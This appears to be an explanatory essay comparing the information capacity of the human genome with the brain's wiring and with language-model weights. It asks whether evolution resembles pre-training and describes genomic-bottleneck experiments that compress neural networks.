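# How much of the human brain is encoded in the genome, and whether evolution resembles pre-training

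## The question, and the biology and machine learning it needs

Every person inherits a genome of about 3.1 billion DNA letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte of computer storage. A brain with roughly a hundred billion nerve cells grows from this genome. Biologists and psychologists have long asked how much of the brain's organisation comes from the genome and how much from experience. Machine learning researchers now ask the same question, partly because of a popular comparison between evolution and the pre-training of a large language model. In this comparison, what a person learns in a lifetime is a comparatively light round of fine-tuning.

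In nine births out of ten, according to the Merck Veterinary Manual, a foal stands within two hours and nurses within three, which leaves little time for trial and error. Children take longer to walk, but they learn language from relatively few words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that they hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and no more than 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two language models from China, the larger of which was trained on 33 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is several hundred thousand times what the child hears, although the word count leaves out everything a child sees and touches. The question is hard because foals and children both seem to start with a great deal in place, yet whatever they start with had to come through a genome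 far too small to list the brain's connections.

Philosophers argued over a version of this question long before anyone knew of DNA. Nativists hold that much of the mind's knowledge or machinery is inborn, while empiricists hold that it comes from experience. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counts Plato and Kant as nativists and Aristotle and Locke as empiricists. In the twentieth century the linguist Noam Chomsky gave nativists their best-known argument, that the speech children hear does not contain enough evidence to settle the grammar they end up with. But nobody could say how much evidence would be enough, or measure how much was inborn. Researchers can now express the capacity of the genome and the size of the brain's wiring diagram in bits (one bit answers one yes-or-no question) and compare the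 two. They can also train a network on about as many words as a child hears and test its grammar. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge, whose history *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) recounts, has invited researchers to train language models on fewer than 10 million or fewer than 100 million words. An English-speaking child hears about 100 million words by the age of twelve, according to the estimate in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026).

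### Genome and brain

The genome is an organism's whole inherited DNA sequence. A gene is a stretch of it that a cell uses to make a particular product, usually a protein. Other stretches control when and in which cells this happens, so one genome can produce both a liver and a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as saying that if genes code for anything, it is the order of amino acids in a protein. They do not code for legs or instincts. A startle reflex, for example, results indirectly from many proteins acting in many cells, all of which also respond to their surroundings.

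Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Its strength, meaning how much effect the signal has, can change with experience, and much of an animal's learning seems to consist of such changes. Zador gives a round figure of more than a thousand synapses per neuron. The connectome is the full list of which neurons connect to which, and how strongly.

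The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and people depend on it for language, planning and most of perception. Its structure is surprisingly uniform. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole sheet repeats one basic circuit with small variations. Below it lie the subcortical areas, including the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which control breathing, hunger and other functions that an animal needs before it has time to learn them. These areas differ much more from one another. If the cortex does repeat one circuit, describing it takes few instructions however large the sheet is, and fewer for its size than describing the more specialised subcortical areas.

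### Inherited, present at birth, innate, unlearned

People use these four words almost interchangeably, and arguments about the brain go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Strictly speaking, an animal inherits DNA and a cell that reads it. Calling a trait inherited is shorthand for saying that the DNA explains why it develops. Heritability is a separate idea, a statistic for how much of the variation between individuals goes with differences in their genes. Humans inherit the trait of having one head, but they all have it, so there is no variation for genes to explain. Walking illustrates both ideas. Nearly every child comes to walk, and *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, a study of more than 70,000 infants, links differences in when they start to differences in their genes.

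Birth is a poor dividing line between what is inherited and what is learned. *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans* (2009) compared when 24 mammal species start walking, counting from conception. Adult brain mass alone accounted for 94% of the variance, and children walk no later than expected for a mammal with their brain mass. As *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains, sheep and elk can run soon after birth because their gestation grew longer, not because the circuits for walking mature ahead of the rest of the brain. So the gap between a foal walking at two hours and a child walking at twelve months mostly reflects when in development each is born, and is weak evidence that foals inherit more. An ability present at birth could also have been learned, since a fetus can already hear.

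"Innate" is the most troublesome of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings in 1991, and that he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later found twenty-six candidate definitions, eight of which survived their scrutiny. The most useful definition for comparing brains with networks is that a trait is innate if it develops reliably without the specific experience it concerns. Puberty is innate in this sense, even though it begins about a decade after birth. So is the song of a bird that has never heard its own species but sings correctly the following spring. The definition has a limit, because such isolation experiments show only that the bird did not need whatever the experimenters withheld, as the psychologist Daniel Lehrman argued in 1953. The bird still had food, light and its own voice while its song developed.

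The remaining definition to consider is "unlearned". Psychologists define learning as a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, and many things are neither learned nor innate, such as the calluses that rubbing produces on a carpenter's palms. Ostriches, in an example from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, have calluses from the start where their legs will press on the ground. Universality is weak evidence that something is innate, because everyone believes that water quenches thirst and presumably everyone learned it. Natural selection is also weak evidence. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* describes the inference from "this is an adaptation" to "this is innate" to "this needs no learning" as highly unreliable. Many abilities are also partly innate and partly learned. A young rat forms a neural map of space the first time it explores an open area, so the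 tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map depends on the place.

### How a large model is made

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Developers first choose the architecture, meaning how many layers there are and what connects to what. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. Its attention mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers also set hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change in response to each error. The weights start as random numbers, so before training the output is gibberish.

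Training needs a loss function, a formula that expresses the model's error as a number. For text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was one half and about ten bits if it was one in a thousand. An algorithm then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Pre-training repeats this over a very large and varied body of data. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, define it as training on large volumes of data by predicting the input itself, before any adaptation to the task of interest. Pre-training the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model adjusted 1.6 trillion weights in this way.

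Fine-tuning continues from the weights that pre-training left. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but changes the data. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives this loss as the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of a given answer, with the question as context. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own response *y* to a question *x*, a reward function scores it, and the weights change in proportion to *A*(*x*, *y*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*). Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gave to its response, ∇log π(*y* | *x*) points in the direction of weight change that would raise that probability fastest, and *A* measures how much better than expected the response scored. The update therefore makes a response more likely if it scored above expectation and less likely if it scored below.

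Real training runs have more stages than this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open language model, lists pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens, then "mid-training" on selected science and reasoning data, an extension to longer inputs, supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The line between pre-training and later stages is partly a convention, so a comparison that depends heavily on exactly where that line falls is suspect.

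A trained model can also adapt without any change to its weights. If its input includes three examples of an unfamiliar task, it will often do the fourth correctly. This is called in-context learning. Frank points out that in language models this ability typically emerges only after vastly more data than a child receives. It also complicates the comparison with people, because both in-context learning and fine-tuning, which does change the weights, look like learning within a lifetime.

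### Inductive bias and the two loops

A flexible learner needs either a lot of data or some reason to prefer simple answers. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say the next number is 10, but the formula 2*n* + (4/3)(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) fits the same four numbers and gives 42 for the fifth. A learner's inductive bias, or prior, is whatever makes it favour some conclusions before it has the data. Every learner needs one, and every learner's bias hurts it on some problems. Learning from little data requires a bias that matches the world well, so a child who masters a language from tens of millions of words presumably has a very good match. Where that match came from is an open question.

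Evolution is the obvious candidate. Zador describes two optimisation processes, one inside the other. In the inner loop, an animal's synapses change as it learns during its life. In the outer loop, natural selection works over generations, and the signal is the number of offspring. Development turns a genome *g* into a newborn brain *w*₀. A learning rule, which also depends on *g*, then uses a lifetime's experience to turn *w*₀ into an adult brain *w*. Animals whose *w* serves them well pass on more copies of *g*, but they don't pass on *w* itself.

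In animals, everything that passes from one generation to the next has to go through the genome, a restriction that Zador named the genomic bottleneck. Ordinary machine learning has no such restriction, since developers who fine-tune a model start from a full copy of its trained weights. This difference is easy to miss because engineers and biologists use the word "learning" differently. Engineers use it for every change between random weights and the finished network, while biologists use it only for changes within a lifetime. Training a network therefore has to do what evolution and learning do together in an animal.

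### Three ways to draw the comparison

On the evolution-as-pre-training view, evolution is like pre-training, and learning during a lifetime is like fine-tuning. A newborn is then like a model that has been trained on trillions of tokens, and experience adjusts abilities that are mostly already present.

On the evolution-as-design view, evolution corresponds to engineers choosing the architecture, learning rule and objectives, while learning during a lifetime corresponds to training the weights, including pre-training.

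On the in-between view, pre-training does part of what evolution does and part of what lifetime learning does. Through a single process, a pre-trained model acquires both a readiness to learn, which animals inherit, and knowledge of particular facts, which people have to learn. Both are stored in the same set of weights.

If evolution is pre-training, *w*₀ must already contain a lot of specific information about the world, and the genome must encode that information in heavily compressed form. Animals that grow up without the relevant experience should still have most of their skills, and learning over a lifetime should add only modestly to what *w*₀ already contained.

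If evolution is design, *w*₀ can be close to random in its fine detail. The genome would have to fix the large-scale layout, the rules by which synapses change, and the brain's reward functions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes the brain's architecture and learning algorithms from its loss and reward functions. A small genome is consistent with this view, but experience has to supply nearly all the content, fast enough to account for a three-year-old's speech, and the foal needs a separate explanation.

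The in-between view requires that we inherit more than a blueprint for a learner but less than a trained mind. The inherited structure would speed up learning about faces, places or language but leave most of the particulars open. The view also requires that pre-training give networks some of the general readiness to learn that animals inherit, as well as facts.

The answer may differ between parts of the brain. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* points out that nativism comes in degrees, and a person can be a nativist about some abilities and an empiricist about others. A brainstem with largely inherited wiring could work alongside a cortex that starts out nearly blank, as long as the instructions for both fit in the genome.

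## Counting the bits: the human genome against the brain's wiring

Whether those instructions fit is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the genome is easier to measure than the wiring.

### The size of the genome

DNA has four letters, so each letter can hold at most two bits. The letters come in pairs, but each letter determines its partner, so a pair holds no more information than a single letter. The 3.1 billion pairs in one set of human chromosomes therefore hold at most 6.2 billion bits, which is 775 MB at eight bits to the byte. Zador rounds to about 1 GB, and Peck and Waxman (2025) round to about 700 MB in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*

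Many people quote 3 GB instead. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this figure in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which argues that our genome has no room for the weights of a pre-trained model. The figure presumably comes from counting one byte per letter. Text files do store DNA that way, using eight bits for each character, but two bits are enough to distinguish four letters. The correction makes the genome four times smaller, which helps Patel's argument.

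Most cells carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, which together take up 1.55 GB at two bits per letter. The second set adds little information because it differs from the first at only about one letter in a thousand. It could be stored as a list of about three million changes to the first set. At 34 bits per change (32 for the position and two for the new letter), the list would take about 13 MB. Larger insertions and deletions add something to this, but the two sets together still hold far less than twice the information in one.

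### How much of the genome matters

Mutations at most positions in human DNA do no noticeable harm. Where mutations are harmful, selection tends to remove them, so the sequence changes more slowly than it would by chance. Geneticists call such DNA constrained and find it by comparing the genomes of different species.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, lined up the genomes of pairs of mammals and looked for unexpectedly long stretches without inserted or deleted letters. They estimated that selection currently preserves 8.2% of the human genome (range 7.1 to 9.2%), which is about 250 million letters, or 63 MB. Only 2.2% of the genome has stayed under constraint in both humans and mice since the lineages separated, because the DNA that regulates genes gains and loses its function fairly quickly.

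The Zoonomia project later compared 240 mammal species. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) used its data to estimate that at least 332 million letters are constrained, which is 10.7% of the genome or 83 MB. They could individually identify 101 million of these letters, 80% of which do not code for protein. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, notes that the 332 million total is about a third higher than the earlier one, and that the method did not account for known differences in mutation rate across the genome. Some of the increase is probably real, because comparing more species also makes weak constraint easier to detect.

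The ENCODE project, which catalogues biochemical activity in DNA, produced a much larger figure of about 80%. Rands and colleagues point out that this number depends on which experiments one counts, and a cell can copy DNA into RNA without the copy doing anything useful.

So the part of the genome that matters holds something like 63 to 83 MB, though this range is less certain than it looks. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) think that constrained DNA probably holds less than two bits per letter, since other sequences would often work equally well. For example, several three-letter codes can stand for the same amino acid. But letters under selection too weak to detect could together add a substantial amount of information.

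Peck and Waxman have a more basic objection. In their model, the effect of every letter depends on every other letter. A population starts from a random genome of 5 million letters and evolves until no single change would improve it. On average this takes only about 17 beneficial mutations, after which any further change is harmful. Every letter is then under constraint, so the usual method would give 10 million bits, even though nearly the whole sequence is as random as it was at the start. Real genomes are not this extreme, but the example shows that information affecting development need not be information about the world the animal will live in. The random letters affect how the organism develops, so they count towards what the genome determines. But selection never chose them, so they contain no information about that world, which is the kind of information evolution would have to supply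 if it resembled pre-training.

Nobody can cleanly separate the part of the 63 to 83 MB that concerns the brain. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain in *The Genomic Code* that an embryo uses the same proteins in different combinations in many tissues, and that most genetic variants slightly affect several traits at once. A gene that controls cell division in the cortex may do the same in the gut. The whole constrained portion is therefore best treated as an upper limit for the brain.

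### The size of the wiring

Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Specifying where a synapse leads means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. Doing this for every synapse takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is about 600,000 times the genome's 6.2 billion bits. Zador calls the shortfall "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly too strong for the whole genome. If only the constrained DNA counts, the ratio rises to between 5.6 and 7.3 million.

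The figure of 37 bits per synapse is debatable, but none of the following changes brings the genome and wiring totals close to each other. Ignoring the order of a neuron's thousand targets, which doesn't matter, saves about nine bits per synapse. If each neuron chose its partners only from the nearest 10,000 cells, the address would take 13 bits instead of 37. Zador also leaves out synaptic strengths, which would add a few bits per synapse, though he suspects that synapses are too noisy for their strengths to need much precision. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex, with 10¹⁰ neurons and at least 10¹⁵ bits, and still find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude.

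This mismatch makes the genomic bottleneck very tight in humans, but not in every animal. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, laid out in much the same way in every individual of an inbred strain. A table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible pair of neurons has 302² entries, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome has a capacity of about 200 million bits, enough room for about two thousand copies of the table, though this doesn't show that the genome contains one.

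The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but a human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons. At a thousand synapses per neuron, a genome of our size could list the connections of only about 340,000 neurons. No known genome is long enough to list all the connections in a human brain. Zador mentions the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, but even that would be too short by a factor of about 15,000. Since genomes can grow much larger than ours, he suggests that the human genome's small size may be an advantage, because it favours general wiring rules over particular details. The experiments with compressed networks in the next section test this idea.

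Patel estimates that current frontier language models have roughly 5 trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight, that is 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the capacity of the genome. Engineers often compress each weight to four bits to save memory, but the ratio would still be above 3,000.

| | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Worm connection table | 9 × 10⁴ | 11 KB |
| Worm genome | 2 × 10⁸ | 25 MB |
| Constrained human DNA | 5 to 6.6 × 10⁸ | 63 to 83 MB |
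| Human genome, one set | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 775 MB |
| 5 trillion weights at 16 bits | 8 × 10¹³ | 10 TB |
| Human wiring at 37 bits per synapse | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 460 TB |

So evolution cannot have passed on anything like a file of trained weights. The view that evolution resembles pre-training can be right only if the useful content of such a file would fit into a few tens of megabytes.

### Humans and chimpanzees

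The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees gives a sense of how little DNA a large change in the brain might need. *MUMmer4* (2018), which describes a program for comparing genomes, reports that 2.78 billion aligned letters of human and chimpanzee DNA are 98.07% identical on average. The remaining 1.93% is about 54 million letters.

Suppose someone has the chimpanzee sequence and wants to write down the human one. They need to know where the two differ and what the new letter is. If each letter differs with probability *p* = 0.0193, independently of the others, the cost per aligned letter is

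−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) + *p* log₂ 3,

where the last term is the choice among the three other letters. This is about 0.17 bits per letter, or 58 MB in total. Roughly half of the changes happened on the chimpanzee's side of the family tree, and the same formula applied to the human half gives 33 MB. If 8 to 11% of those changes fell in constrained DNA, they would amount to about 3 MB. The true figure for the aligned DNA is probably lower, since constrained DNA is by definition the part that changes least. And those 3 MB also have to cover differences in skin, gut, immune system and everything else.

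The calculation leaves out about 300 million human letters that the program couldn't align. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) presents the first genomes of other apes without such gaps. Earlier versions could not resolve some of the fastest-changing regions, including families of genes found in only one lineage, so a 3 MB estimate based on them misses some of the most likely places for human-specific changes. Counting letters would exaggerate the information in these regions, though. Duplicating a gene of 50,000 letters adds 100,000 bits of sequence to the genome, but "copy this stretch to there" takes only about a hundred bits to write. The duplication can still have a large effect on the animal. A bigger cortex may also take few bits to specify, if it only requires certain cells to keep dividing for longer.

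### What a short program can build

The duplicated gene shows that the count so far ignores patterns. The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is what it takes to specify an arbitrary brain, whose connections follow no pattern. Kolmogorov complexity is a better measure of the size of a patterned object. For a string of symbols *x*, the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops, on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a billion zeros has a very low *K* because a one-line program can print it, while a record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of about a billion.

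Short programs can produce very large outputs. Zador and Shuvaev et al. both give the example of the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which lays out a grid of any size. Short programs can also produce less regular results. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One with five internal states and two symbols takes about 50 bits to describe, and the longest-running of these that eventually stops runs for 47,176,870 steps.

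But not every long string has a short program that prints it. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than *n* bits, so they cannot print all 2ⁿ strings of length *n*, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Similarly, if everything else about development stays fixed, genomes of 6.2 billion bits can lead to at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion different brains, a vanishing fraction of all possible wirings. The genomic bottleneck limits how many different brains evolution could have selected from, but not how large or intricate each one can be. We also can't tell from this count whether a short program can build a brain that can recognise a face or walk.

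Development also draws on the environment. The conditional complexity *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input. If *x* is a copy of *y*, this is a few bits, however long *x* is. For a brain, *y* includes everything an embryo and a child can rely on finding around them. A genome that exploits these regularities is like a short program that calls a very large library.

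If parents everywhere showed their children pictures of bears, genes that make children attend to what their parents point at would give every child the concept of a bear, even though a full description of a bear would take far more bits than those genes contain. Evolution might also encode operations on what the brain has already learned, such as copying a circuit from one region and combining it with another. A few such instructions could in principle specify something elaborate, but nobody has shown that genomes do this with learned circuits.

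The library argument makes it much easier to believe that a small genome is enough for a human adult, but it gives less support to the evolution-as-pre-training view. The child in the example would have no concept of a bear without seeing one or a picture of one, so the concept isn't innate in the sense used here. The bits describing the bear arrive through the child's eyes. Evolution supplied a tendency to pick them up, which fits the evolution-as-design view at least as well. The library argument also only helps a little to explain skills that an animal has before the relevant experience. A foal in the womb has access to the laws of physics, its mother's body and its own movements, but it has never seen the ground.

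An embryo also relies on things it inherits besides DNA. Mitchell and Cheney list the proteins in the egg and the packaging of its chromosomes, which determines which stretches of DNA the cell can read. If the genome is a program, the egg is the computer that runs it, and the 775 MB do not include it. The egg is unlikely to hold much additional information about the brain's wiring, though, because, as Mitchell and Cheney point out, the genomes of the previous generation direct the making of both the proteins and the packaging. Some theorists of development also count the environment and, in certain species, culture as inherited. Human culture passes on a great deal, but each child has to learn it.

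### The genome as a generative model

If the genome is not a list of connections, a blueprint is also a poor comparison for it. Mitchell and Cheney explain that each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular neuron. A computer program is closer because it describes a process, but it suggests readable instructions with a fixed outcome, and genetically identical animals raised in near-identical conditions still turn out different. A recipe allows for variation and leaves much of the process to chemistry, but Mitchell and Cheney find it too vague to build a theory on.

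Their own proposal borrows from a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, in a narrow middle layer. Its decoder expands these numbers back into an image. Training reduces the difference between the original image and the result. Because the middle layer is narrow, the network cannot store every picture of a horse and has to capture what horses have in common. Each latent variable is also a range of values rather than an exact one, so the decoder can sample from these ranges and produce an image of a horse that was not in the training data.

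In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and development is the decoder. A gene's product can raise or lower the activity of other genes, and the strength of each influence depends on how tightly molecules bind to particular stretches of DNA. Mitchell and Cheney treat these influences as the weights of a network, and mutation and selection adjust those weights over generations. The network makes some outcomes far more likely than others but does not fully determine what each cell does, which also depends on physical factors such as protein folding and membrane tension.

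The analogy explains several facts that a blueprint analogy would not. Most traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and most variants affect several traits, just as each latent variable in an autoencoder can influence many features of an image. Yet breeders can change one trait without disturbing the rest, and users of image models can likewise change a face's age without changing its expression. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge that the analogy fails in places. An embryo builds its own decoder as it grows, with each new type of cell reading the DNA differently. Evolution never compares an animal with a target image, and only reproductive success feeds back into the genome. Mitchell and Cheney also leave open what the genome's "data format" is, so their account is still a framework and makes few predictions that an experiment could refute.

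The paper's main contribution to the bit count is the idea that a genome specifies a range of acceptable brains rather than a single one. If many wirings would serve an animal equally well, evolution only has to rule out the bad ones. If one wiring in a million is good enough, picking out the good ones takes about 20 bits, however many bits it would take to list all the synapses.

Zador also describes evolution as extracting regularities from the world, over hundreds of millions of years and quadrillions of animals. Evolution resembles pre-training in this respect, since both compress a large amount of data into a smaller store. But the stores differ in size by a factor of thousands, and the genome produces a growing body, which then has to do its own learning.

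### How fast selection can add information

Capacity is only an upper limit. Selection has to put the information there, and biologists disagree about how fast it can do so.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has *N* offspring on average, a species gains at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run. The reasoning is that in a stable population only two of the *N* offspring replace their parents, and choosing half of a set conveys one bit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, gives the example of 16 children per couple, where selection can convey three bits. Worden measures information by how far a species has narrowed down its traits. For example, a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit.

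This allowance covers all traits. Worden gives the brain a tenth of a bit per generation for illustration. Over the roughly 100 million generations since animals first had complex eyes, this adds up to 10 million bits, or just over 1 MB, which is an approximate upper limit on the design information in any animal's brain.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999, using a model that Worden describes in order to attack it. Each individual has a genome of *G* bits, every bit is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. In a random population the average fitness is *G*/2 and the standard deviation is √*G*/2, so removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.4√*G*. Without sex, the variation among the survivors soon runs out, and further gains depend on new mutations,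 which yield up to about one bit per generation. With sex, each child receives a new mixture of its parents' genes, which restores the variation and lets the population gain on the order of √*G* bits again in the next generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden's main objection is that fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, and a single zero makes a product zero. The objection is only partly convincing, because selection in MacKay's model depends only on which individuals rank in the fitter half, and a product of positive numbers ranks individuals in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. A letter that helps in one genome but does harm in another, as in Peck and Waxman's example, is a more serious problem for the model.

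Worden also argues that sex could not speed evolution up that much, because each new variant still needs many generations to spread. He calculates that an innovation of 40 bits, acquired in ten steps that each raise fitness by 2%, would take about 1,300 generations. But he assumes that the steps happen one after another. In a sexual population, thousands of variants can spread at the same time, each changing only slightly in frequency per generation, and this simultaneous spread produces MacKay's extra bits.

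Hledík, Barton and Tkačik have since proved a more general bound. They define information as the sum of ψ log₂(ψ/φ) over all possible states of a population, where ψ is the probability of a state with selection and φ is its probability without selection. This information can increase by at most *kNC* per generation, where *N* is the population size, *k* is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The bound is looser than Worden's by a factor of about *N*. Populations can come close to it only when selection on each letter is weak, and Worden's stricter limit applies when selection is strong.

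With an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness (*C* = 0.03), the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill at most a tenth of the human genome with information in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions would have undone part of the progress.

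The choice of bound matters most for the recent past. The human brain grew rapidly over about two million years, or some 80,000 generations of 25 years. Worden's limit of a tenth of a bit per generation would allow it about one kilobyte of new design in that time, and Worden concludes that language must rest mainly on abilities that other primates already had. A limit of 600 bits per generation would allow 6 MB for the whole body, more than the roughly 3 MB of constrained differences estimated above. The speed of selection alone therefore isn't enough to determine how much of human language is inherited.

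## Compressing a trained network through an artificial genome

Zador's suggestion that a small genome favours general wiring rules is hard to test on animals, because nobody can rerun evolution with a bigger genome. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues experimented on artificial networks instead. During training, they repeatedly compressed a network's weights into a much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, and rebuilt the weights from it. They then measured how well the rebuilt network did its task before any further training, the equivalent of what an animal can do at birth.

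### The algorithm

The large network, which does the task, is the phenotype network, or p-network. The small one is the genomic network, or g-network, and is used only to produce the p-network's weights. Each neuron in the p-network has a label of binary digits, which Shuvaev and colleagues compare to the presence or absence of molecular tags on a real neuron. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all the p-network's weights. Growing nerve fibres also find their targets partly by recognising molecules on other cells, although Shuvaev and colleagues don't offer their scheme as a realistic model of development.

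Their simplest test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The p-network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 636,010 adjustable numbers in all. Each label had ten digits, so a g-network had 20 inputs. Every layer had its own g-network, and in the most accurate version the whole artificial genome came to 1,973 numbers, 322 times fewer than the p-network. Training went as follows:

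1. Start the p-network with random weights and train it briefly on the task (10,000 images, a sixth of the training set).
2. Train the g-networks to reproduce the weights that the p-network has reached, with pairs of labels as input.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-networks' output, which only approximates them.
4. Go back to training the p-network, now from these weights, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

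The g-networks are too small to memorise every weight, so each replacement loses detail. Further training makes up for some of the loss, and over hundreds of cycles the p-network reaches weights that do the task and follow a pattern simple enough for the g-networks to express. In a deeper network, the g-networks' early output was so poor that training couldn't recover from it, so Shuvaev and colleagues had to blend it in gradually.

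They write the goal as minimising

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*).

Here *E*₀(*G*) is the error of the p-network built from genome *G* before any training, *H*(*G*) is the information in the genome, and the positive number γ sets how much error is worth accepting for a smaller genome. In practice, they used the number of parameters as a stand-in for *H*(*G*), fixed that number in advance, and looked for the lowest error at that size. The formula favors networks that perform well before training and has no term for how fast they learn afterwards.

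Indirect encoding, in which a compact description generates a network's weights, is older than this work. In 2009 Kenneth Stanley and colleagues evolved small pattern-producing networks that computed the strength of a connection from the positions of the two neurons it joined. In 2016 David Ha and colleagues trained similar "hypernetworks" by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) lists related attempts to compress the rules by which connections change, rather than the connections themselves.

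### Performance before training

The second image task used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on both tasks.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
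| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

As a control, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated MNIST weights at random. Accuracy dropped to 10%, so the skill depended on which weight went where. But the shuffled network then learned markedly faster than usual. Shuffling preserves the overall spread of weight sizes, which a genome could specify in very few bits. So even a tiny amount of inherited information, none of it about digits, can speed up learning. On the evolution-as-design view, this is the sort of contribution a genome would make.

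Compression also made the network's hidden units more like Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle and resemble neurons in the early visual cortex. Without compression, the units tended to respond to the shapes of individual digits.

The method also worked for networks that learn from reward. In the video game BeamRider, the p-network had 3.3 million parameters, and its initial score stayed close to the trained network's up to about 3,500-fold compression. Results for Space Invaders were similar. The BeamRider ratio is the highest in the paper, but training only about doubled a random network's score, so there was relatively little skill to preserve.

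HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, allowed much less compression because its network had only 6,092 parameters. With 4.9-fold compression, the network made it run nearly as well on the first attempt as a trained network did. Uncompressed networks often moved the animal forward in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, while compressed networks made it run normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, the compressed network did badly at first but recovered over several hundred attempts. An uncompressed network trained under normal gravity took much longer, apparently because it had to unlearn the odd movements. This is the paper's best evidence for Zador's idea that a small genome can be an advantage, although fivefold compression is a very mild bottleneck.

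Shuvaev and colleagues simulated a population to illustrate why selection would favour skill at birth. Each individual's probability *p* of still being alive follows *p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*)[1 − α(1 − *c*(*t*))], where *c*(*t*) is accuracy at time *t* and α sets how dangerous mistakes are. Individuals with compressed weights replaced those that started blank within several dozen generations. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why so many mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

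### A head start without faster learning

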